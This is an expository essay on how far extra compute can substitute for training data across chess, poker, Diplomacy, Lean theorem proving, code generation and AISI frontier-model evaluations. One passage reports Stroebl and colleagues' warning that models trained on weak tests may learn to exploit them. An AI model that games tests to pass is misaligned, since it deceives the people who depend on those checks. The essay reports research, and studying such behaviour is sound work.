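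The ceiling on Stockfish 8's rating may partly reflect the engine's own limits rather than an approach to perfect chess. According to Hippke's earlier post *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish 11 was about 150 points stronger on the same hardware by August 2020. Another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining at least 70 points per doubling of the positions searched per move up to about 4 million, whereas Stockfish 8 dropped below that rate at around 1 million. Draws also contribute to the ceiling. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, and two very strong players draw so often that even a real difference in skill produces a small difference in rating.

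In an earlier post, Hippke estimated that the modern engine Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov, who was rated about 2,850, on an ordinary 486 computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat him three years later. Hippke simulated the 486 by limiting the number of positions the engine could search, but left its memory at modern levels. Measurements of Stockfish's speed on old processors moved the date to 1997 in the 2021 post, though this estimate may be off by a factor of a few in computing power. Home computers running the best programs of their time did not reach that level until about 2006, so better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

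Hippke ran the reverse experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, with similar results. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version in fast games, but good desktop processors had become only eight times faster in the meantime. The faster processors closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap, depending on which rating list is used to measure it, and better software accounted for the rest.

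But software and computing are hard to separate here. Stockfish's developers test changes to the program by playing thousands of fast games, which nobody could have done on a 486. The 2021 version also scores positions with a neural network trained on evaluations from an earlier Stockfish. Some of what Hippke counts as better software is therefore the product of past computing that can run on a slow machine.

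### Chess without search

The chess transformer built by Ruoss and colleagues stores the results of search in its weights on a much larger scale. It plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead, but it was trained on positions that the Stockfish engine had evaluated by searching, so its strength doesn't show that data can replace search.

Human games supplied a varied set of positions, but nearly everything the network learned about how to play them came from search. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning. The network learned to predict those estimates, not to copy the human moves. Ruoss and colleagues put the total at 8,864 days of search on one processor, or about 24 years.

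Training did not capture all of Stockfish's playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included their network, Stockfish with the settings used to produce the labels, AlphaZero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. For the two self-play programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, the middle column gives results when the network judges each legal move once, without further search.

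| Program | Elo rating without search | Elo rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| The transformer, and Stockfish as its teacher | 2,299 | 2,711 |

In each case, removing the search lowers playing strength by 400 to 500 points. The self-play networks had also learned from the results of search, so none of the three is an example of strong chess without search. They differ in whether the search happened before the game or during it.

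Labeling positions with longer Stockfish searches would not have closed the gap, at least for a small version of the network. When Stockfish spent ten times as long on each estimate, the network's accuracy on chess puzzles stayed at about 83–84%. The number of positions the network was trained on mattered more, as did whether it learned an evaluation or only the best move. With the same number of examples, networks that learned evaluations were about 250 points stronger than one that learned only Stockfish's chosen moves.

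The transformer also needed a little search at the end of games. When several moves were almost certain to win, it could switch between plans and never finish the game, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose among the transformer's top five moves in those positions. They think a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations is unlikely to become much stronger than Stockfish. AlphaZero avoids that limit because it trains its network on the results of its own search, which improves whenever the network does.

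### Hidden information

AlphaZero's search doesn't work in poker because players can't see one another's cards. A chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but the value of a poker bet depends on how often the player makes the same bet with a bad hand. If a player bets as much as is already in the pot, the opponent must risk one pot to win two, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. A player who bluffs less often gets no calls on good hands, and one who bluffs more often loses money to callers. The best strategy therefore chooses moves at random in exact proportions, which a search for a single best move can't find.

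Researchers solved this by changing the algorithm. One replacement, regret matching, keeps a running total for each action of how much better the player would have done by always choosing it. The player then picks actions in proportion to their positive totals. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Halving the remaining error takes at most about four times as many rounds, which again requires more computation but no human games.

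*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) lists chess, Go and poker among the successes of self-play without human data. It also states that, with enough compute and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. Self-play also worked in six-player poker, where this guarantee does not hold.

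Other games with hidden information give similar results. In Stratego, players arrange their pieces in secret, and there are around 10⁵³⁵ possible game states. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how DeepMind's DeepNash learned the game by self-play and reached third place on the online platform Gravon. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes a former world champion who, before DeepNash, had never heard of a program that came close to beating an experienced player. By 2026, such training no longer needed much compute. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a player for an online strategy game in which opponents can't see each other's full position. After seven days on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human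 players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

### Games that depend on human conventions

Self-play has a different problem when a player has to cooperate with people. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own, and the team can give only a limited number of hints. Experienced players give hints extra meanings, so pointing out a red card may mean "play this now". Copies of one program can develop a code that works perfectly among themselves but that a human partner can't understand. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which self-play agents did poorly with people or human-like partners in Hanabi, and argue that even infinite compute would not guarantee a good result.

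Search cannot discover which codes people use, because many codes would work equally well under the rules and the rules do not determine which ones people choose. According to information theory, search cannot discover facts about the world for the same reason.

Diplomacy provides the most direct comparison of agents trained with and without human data. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write down their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version, players are not allowed to talk. An attack often needs support from another player's unit, and the two orders must match exactly, so players have to guess what others expect of them. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn.

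Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. Like AlphaZero, it combined a network with search, but each search looked one turn ahead for an equilibrium. To discover useful orders among so many, it made small local changes to orders that already looked good. They first tried it on a two-player version with the same map and rules, where it averaged 87% against top human players over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. The enormous number of possible orders was thus no obstacle to learning without human data. (DORA was still far from an equilibrium, since an agent trained specifically to beat it won 90% of the time.)

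The results changed with seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent in games with six copies of another, so an equal share of the points would be 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent, searches with networks trained on human games. The "human start" agent first learned from human games and then improved by self-play, but still drew its candidate orders from the human-trained network.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Average score |
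|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |

DORA was nearly unbeatable among its own copies but below average among agents that played like people. The last row is the most telling because its two agents used the same algorithm and differed only in their random starting point, so each run had apparently settled on its own conventions. DORA did better against DipNet, a weaker human-like agent that Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained on more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019), scoring 22.8% against six copies of it.

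In the 2022 work, Bakhtin and colleagues looked for a way to keep human conventions while gaining strength from self-play. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximises

expected score − λ × (KL divergence from a model of human play)

A large λ keeps the strategy close to what people do, and a small one lets the agent pursue points. During training, the simulated players use a range of values to represent people who follow convention more or less closely. Diplodocus itself plays with a small λ, choosing strong moves in response to the human-like behaviour it predicts from others.

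"Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning" compared agents with identical network designs in games against a mixed group of programs. DORA, which used self-play and no human data, scored 13%. An agent with human data and search but no self-play scored 14%. An agent that started from human data and then trained by unrestricted self-play scored only 15%, because it drifted away from human conventions as training continued. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Strong play required both self-play and human data that kept influencing the agent throughout training.

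The agents ranked in the same order in a tournament with human players. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six anonymous humans, drawn from 62 participants who ranged from beginners to experts. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. With 50 games per agent, the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but the gap between it and DORA is about three times the standard error.

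In other games, human data has served a different purpose. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, also trained with a penalty for departing from human play, but mainly to learn faster and to find good actions among a huge number of possibilities. DORA's two-player result shows that more computing or better exploration can replace human data used in that way, but its seven-player result shows that they could not replace the data Diplodocus used to predict what its human partners would do.

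## Experiments with theorem provers and programming models

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, and the answer doesn't depend on what other people expect, as good play in Diplomacy does. Formal mathematics therefore has the two features that made self-play work in chess, an accurate verifier and a simulator. Programming has them in a weaker form, because a program can pass every test a computer runs on it and still be wrong.

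### What Lean and test suites can check

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check. A user starts from a statement and applies tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. One tactic might split "P and Q" into two goals. Lean turns the finished series of tactics into a complete logical argument, and its core program, the kernel, checks every step. A wrong proof can pass only if the kernel has a fault, so false acceptances are practically nonexistent and do not limit the gains from more attempts, as they would with a faulty verifier.

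Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what a mathematician intended, so anyone relying on a formal proof still has to read the statement carefully. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a theorem prover on Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research conjectures written in Lean, and found several faulty entries when the prover produced short disproofs of them. For instance, the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis and was false as written.

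A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so it accepts a wrong program whenever no test triggers the mistake. It can also reject correct code. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the tests from CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed, often because the problem allowed several right outputs and the tests accepted only one. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software, 11.3% of the problems had tests whose results on the same code varied between runs.

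### AlphaZero's method applied to proofs

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe, adapts the AlphaZero loop to Lean. One difference from chess shaped the whole design. Every chess game starts from the same position, but a prover needs a large supply of different statements to practise on, and people have written few of them in Lean. The system was built in four stages:

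1. **Imitation.** A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to copy 300,000 individual steps from human-written Lean proofs.
2. **Translation.** Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and DeepMind used these to start training a language model as a translator. The translator turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. On a sample of 50 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems it was right only 60% of the time. A wrong translation is still a definite statement, though, and AlphaProof can practise by proving or disproving it.
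3. **Reinforcement learning.** The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof needs, a tree search follows the promising ones, and Lean checks the result. Each tactic costs one point, which favours short proofs. The network trains on the proofs and disproofs that the search finds. A scheduler favours problems that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and allows more search after failures.
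4. **Further training on one problem.** For a hard target, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then repeats the third stage on the variants and the target together, at inference time.

The translation took the equivalent of about 100,000 days of computing on one of Google's AI chips (TPUs), and the reinforcement learning took another 80,000. People supplied the questions, the textbooks and a few example proofs, but AlphaProof itself found nearly all the proofs it learned from.

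Hubert and colleagues measured the finished system on past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and on held-out problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

| Computing per problem, on one TPU | Method | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days | Further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
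| 500 days | Further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Compute rises 360,000-fold from the first row to the last, a much wider range than in any of the chess experiments. Each tenfold increase added, on average, about 4.5 percentage points on the IMO problems and 5 on the Putnam problems. The last tenfold increase added 4.4 and 10.6 points respectively, so there is no sign of a plateau. These returns are logarithmic, and on this evidence proving competition theorems seems to be a chess-like skill. In the lower two rows, however, AlphaProof trained on variants of many target problems at the same time, so what it learned from one target may have helped with another. Spending 500 TPU days on a single problem might not work as well.

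AlphaProof's success rate varied widely by subject. After the longest training, it solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Lean checks proofs in all three subjects equally well, so verification can't explain the gap. Differences in practice material may partly explain it, because the translator correctly translated 81% of sample IMO problems in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics.

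The same pattern appeared at the 2024 IMO. After experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, with two to three days of further training for each. It proved neither of the two combinatorics problems. A separate program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver medal score one point short of gold.

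### Solve rates and budgets in 2026

Two years later, general language models were proving theorems in Lean without AlphaProof's special training. Moalla and colleagues connected several of them to Lean with a simple program, h1. The model edits a proof file, sees Lean's error messages after every edit, and can search Lean's library of known theorems. If it submits a proof that fails the final check, it continues in a fresh context with a summary of what it has learned so far. It stops only when it succeeds or the money runs out. Some successful attempts went through hundreds of summaries, and the longest ran for 95 hours.

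This makes it possible to plot the solve rate against cost in dollars. One test is a random sample of 100 research conjectures from Formal Conjectures that mathematicians have already settled. AlphaProof had solved 50 of them.

| Model | Smaller budget per problem | Solved | Larger budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | about $0.30 | 50 | $4.89 | 64 |
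| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 | $150 | 73 |

Both models gained roughly ten problems for every tenfold increase in budget, though this estimate is crude because it uses only two points per model. A better model can solve as many problems on a smaller budget. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 problems at less than $9 per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro needed $25 per problem to solve that many. GPT-5.6 Sol went on to solve 78.

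Proving competition problems has become much cheaper since AlphaProof. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 of 672 Putnam problems (89%) for an average of $1.08 each. AlphaProof solved 56% of the held-out problems from the same collection, using 500 TPU days on each. Some of the difference could come from the problems appearing in newer models' training data, which Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure. The 2026 IMO is a better test of GPT-5.6 Sol because its problems appeared after the model's release. The model proved all six for about $8 each.

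AlphaProof solved 96% of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, with two minutes of computing per problem, which left little room for improvement. *OProver* (2026) likewise reports that its prover's gains from extra compute flattened earlier on miniF2F than on the harder Putnam problems, where they stayed comparatively steady across all budgets.

A flat curve can also come from the software around the model. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while another simple program, AxProverBase, solved 18. AxProverBase has the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, so most of the money goes to repeated text. Results also depend on how long the model thinks at each step. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of the 100 problems at $20.63 each when set to think briefly, and 99 at $5.34 each when set to think for longer.

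Other improvements reduce compute by a fixed share. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) describes a controller that uses failed attempts to predict whether another try is worthwhile. The controller reached the same accuracy on Putnam problems with 28.9% less compute. On a chart of accuracy against compute with a logarithmic compute axis, that moves the curve left by about a seventh of the distance between one power of ten and the next.

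### Many attempts at programming problems

Brown and colleagues provided early evidence that repeated attempts work for code by letting DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open-weight model, try each SWE-bench Lite repair up to 250 times. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt. With 250 attempts, at least one passed the tests for 56% of the faults, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Five attempts with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o (29.6% compared with 24.0%) and cost less than a third as much.

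Repeated sampling works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, rose from 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. If so, 10,000 times the inference compute did not make up for the missing data.

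Repeated sampling also needs tests that can identify a correct answer. On math word problems without an automatic check, a Llama model's coverage, the share of problems it solved in at least one attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, choosing an answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model improved accuracy at best from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods often failed to pick out the correct answers. The 56% on SWE-bench Lite also relies on the benchmark's own tests. A programmer who wants that result on a new bug needs equally good tests before the fix exists.

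Stroebl and colleagues measured how much weak tests distort such results. Models sampled solutions to HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, until one passed the original tests, and a much larger hidden set of tests then checked whether it was correct. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the hidden tests more often. This limited the accuracy that repeated sampling could reach, and for several weak models the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. The faulty solutions that passed the original tests were also less readable, with poorer naming and commenting.

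Stroebl and colleagues also warn that models trained with tests that let incorrect code pass may learn to exploit the gaps. Work on proofs suggests that a verifier is more useful when it gives feedback during an attempt than when it only accepts or rejects finished ones. Brown and colleagues made 250 independent attempts at each software repair, and expected that learning from earlier failures would help. In h1, the model sees Lean's response to every edit. Moalla and colleagues expect this approach to carry over to programming in large codebases, though their experiments cover only Lean.

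### Searching by mutation and selection

Solutions to some problems can be scored rather than just passed or failed, so a system can improve a program step by step. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, keeps a collection of programs with their scores. It shows a language model a few of the best programs and asks for a new variation. It then runs the new program and adds it to the collection if it works. Repeating this many thousands of times gradually raises the scores.

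FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, with three possible values for each coordinate, the largest known cap set had 496 points. FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. Its successor AlphaEvolve, from 2025, edits longer programs with stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and multiplied by applying the method repeatedly, so the number of multiplications for an n×n matrix grows as n to the power log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792, down from log₄ 49 ≈ 2.807.

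Neither result required examples of better solutions, and none were known. Both relied on an exact score, so searching more carried no risk of over-optimisation.

*ProofEvolve* (2026) applies the idea to Lean. Seven of eight combinations of open-weight model and reasoning setting produced more verified proof steps per theorem as the budget grew. The exception, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at low reasoning effort, gained nothing from a larger budget.

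Evolutionary search is not always the best use of compute, however. AlphaProof Nexus, a later Google DeepMind system, evolves proof sketches using language model judges, parallel provers and AlphaProof. Moalla and colleagues compared it with h1 on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with both running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On five problems that both solved at least once, AlphaProof Nexus succeeded in 76% of attempts at a mean cost of $317 per success. A single long h1 attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time for $121. On a sixth problem, AlphaProof Nexus found a proof, while all sixteen h1 attempts failed.

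### How few examples are enough

AlphaProof still needed a million human problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human problems too. One language model invents programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. In each task, the model has to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs.

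For inventing a task, the model earns

reward = 1 − s

where s is the share of its own attempts that succeed, but it earns nothing if s is 0 or 1. A task that it solves one time in four therefore earns 0.75, while trivial and impossible tasks earn nothing. This keeps the practice near the limit of what the model can do, as a well-matched opponent does in self-play.

After this training, which used only programs, a general model with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 points on mathematics tests, and a coding model of the same size gained 15.2. On mathematics and programming combined, the system beat earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems by 1.8 points on average. Coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, so the models that started with more ability also gained more. "Zero data" here means no data beyond what the language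 models had already learned from in their initial training.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single human-written exercise. They did this separately with two exercises, one of them about wind pressure on a sail, and the model made 1,024 attempts at the exercise in every training step. The better exercise raised the model's score on a 500-problem test from 36.0% to 73.6%, as much as training on 1,209 exercises did. Test scores kept rising long after the model had mastered the exercise.

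The sail exercise can't have taught the model much mathematics, and the training mostly brought out ability the model already had. Before the training, the model usually got everything right up to the last step, a cube root, and 58% of its answers were 12.7. The rewarded answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Training that encouraged varied answers without rewarding correct ones raised the test score by 27.4 points, nearly three quarters of the full gain. Wang and colleagues also found that much of the improvement from some exercises came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

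A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology. The same explanation probably applies, because a mathematics problem contains no facts about chemistry.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning at the time only made a model's existing abilities easier to use. If so, computing can't replace the data that gave the model those abilities. They tested their claim by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning. A model that had learned something new should solve problems that the original could not solve in any number of attempts.

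The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in both programming and mathematics. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had answered correctly, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let a model solve new problems.

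On this account, reinforcement learning uses training compute to reduce the compute needed at inference. The trained model finds in one attempt what the original model would find in a hundred, but it loses some rarer solutions. Someone with a good verifier and enough compute for many attempts might therefore prefer the original model.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) replied in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* with an experiment that controlled everything the model had seen. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. On problems within the original range, coverage with 128 attempts did not improve, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally,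 raised coverage on longer problems by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too easy or too hard.

The same experiment shows how much data the model needs before reinforcement learning works. Zhang and colleagues set the arithmetic problems in a kind of story that the model had rarely or never seen. Reinforcement learning failed when such stories made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, but at 1% it worked even on the longest problems.

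In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) studied models that have every necessary skill but have never combined them. The task was to transform five-digit strings with two operations, one that rotates the digits and one that adds three to the first digit. Three small language models learned each operation separately from examples, then saw 0, 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. Each model then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the models' success rates on new combinations with one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

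| Combined examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Without combined examples, the two Qwen models never found a correct solution, so they had no rewards to learn from. But Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

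The table also allows a direct comparison of data with computing, using models that had seen 100 combined examples and then received either reinforcement learning or 200 more examples. For Qwen3, the extra examples worked better, with 75% success against 45% for reinforcement learning. The two were about equal for Gemma, and reinforcement learning was better for Qwen2.5, with 31% against 19%. Even on one artificial task, how well computing replaced examples depended on the model.

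In other experiments, too, the outcome depended largely on the starting point. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a 1-billion-parameter model at various stages of its original training. According to Qu's summary, this improved both single attempts and coverage with many attempts, whereas the usual sequence of imitating worked solutions before reinforcement learning mainly improved single attempts. The pattern Yue and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the order of the training stages.

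The remaining disagreement is about how far a model can go beyond what it knows. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved puzzles with more numbers and with solution structures they had not seen in training. *OMEGA* (2025) used a harder test, with mathematics problems that require a different strategy from the practised one. Reinforcement learning greatly improved success on the practised skills, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, but success on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

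Most of these experiments used small models and short training. AlphaProof, which had 80,000 TPU days of reinforcement learning, is a better guide to what large amounts of computing can do. In a comparison much like the one by Yue and colleagues, Hubert and colleagues gave versions of AlphaProof from different points in its training increasing amounts of search on past IMO problems. The final version solved about 30% with 300 steps of search per problem, and earlier versions did not reach that rate at any budget tested, even with vastly more search. In this case, training had added ability that no practical amount of search alone could supply.

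## The same models compared across different fields

The experiments on proofs and programs each used their own models, budgets and scoring, so they can't show whether extra computing helps mathematics more than medicine, for example. Answering that requires testing the same models under the same rules in every field. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) came closest to such a test in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models.

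### One procedure for seven benchmarks

The main experiment covered six models, three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4). They worked on five benchmarks:

- **FrontierMath:** 12 expert-level mathematics problems. A program checks the answers.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** 100 expert questions from many academic subjects. A language model compares each answer with the known one.
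- **TerminalBench:** 86 tasks on a computer's command line, checked by software tests.
- **SWE-Bench Pro:** 100 changes to real software, also checked by tests.
- **HealthBench:** 100 difficult medical conversations. A language model scores the replies against a list of criteria that doctors wrote.

McFadyen and colleagues added AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must get past computer security to find a hidden text, and five had attempted a long simulated attack on a company network. In total, twelve different models took part, all released between April 2025 and April 2026.

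The budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on the simulated attack. Whenever the working text grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary so that the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the software reported after each submission whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other five, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

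An attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later submitted a wrong answer. The results are therefore closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user would see. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer kept it.

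### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The study compared success at its own budgets with success at the budgets that published evaluations usually allow. Published evaluations on the two software benchmarks usually limit time or turns, so McFadyen and colleagues converted those limits into tokens. The last column below gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Mean gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
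|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

Mean gains were about as small in software as in medicine, but the usual TerminalBench budget is already so large that the study raised it by little more than a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath, although this estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from such a small increase. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 AISI post about the same research, starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two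 software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is the exception, because its scores barely improved even though its budget rose more than 600-fold.

The ± figures for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are nearly as large as the gains. Each gain is an average over models, so the ± figures most likely show how much the models differed, with some gaining perhaps twice the average and others hardly anything.

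The FrontierMath result is also based on only 12 problems. Six models attempted each problem ten times, for a total of 720 attempts, and the gain of 11.7 points amounts to 84 more successes. These successes are not independent evidence, because a model that goes from never solving a problem to always solving it gains 8.3 points from that problem alone. The problems are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. A better reason to believe the result is that it agrees with the much larger experiments on formal proofs.

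### Which curves were still rising

McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still rising if, when the token budget ran out, success was growing by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that test, the capture-the-flag curves were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models, and the TerminalBench curves were still rising at 10 million for all six. In the simulated network attack, the curves were still rising for three of the five models.

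The threshold of one point per tenfold increase in budget is low. It requires a gain of only 0.3 points over the last doubling, and two late successes among a model's 355 capture-the-flag attempts would be enough. But the cyber results don't depend on such small numbers. According to AISI, models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and the latest models scored even higher with over 100 million.

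On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens, and only Opus 4.6 was still improving. Results on SWE-Bench Pro followed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

Newer models thus tend to get more out of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement between generations into three parts. Newer models solved harder tasks on every benchmark tested, and they solved the same tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench. The third part, solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, was uneven, with no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

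### What correctness feedback was worth

Comparing attempts with and without feedback from a verifier directly measures what the verifier adds. The table shows how many points models gained between their first submission and their best result, and how often attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Attempts without feedback that ended in repetition |
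|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 98% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 92% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 66% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 100% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 94% |

Feedback made by far the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain. The difference on SWE-Bench Pro was also statistically significant, but the other three differences were not. A likely reason is that models working on software or FrontierMath can run code to check part of their work. On Humanity's Last Exam they have no tools, so without feedback a model may stop at a wrong answer. When told that the answer is wrong, it keeps searching, and the gains continued for 12 or 13 submissions.

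Lucky guessing explains less of this than one might expect, since McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions. But the feedback came from the answer key, which someone with a real question of this kind wouldn't have, so they would be closer to the 9.3 points than to the 25.2. Even the lower figure is an overestimate, because it counts correct answers that the model submitted and then abandoned.

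### Why a flat curve may come from the test

The last column of the table also weakens any conclusion from the flat curves. On HealthBench, every attempt without feedback ended in repetition before the model used up its 10 million tokens. The curve is flat up to 10 million mostly because the models had stopped, so it doesn't show what they would have done with another 9 million tokens if something had kept them working. On TerminalBench, however, a third of the attempts without feedback did run out of tokens.

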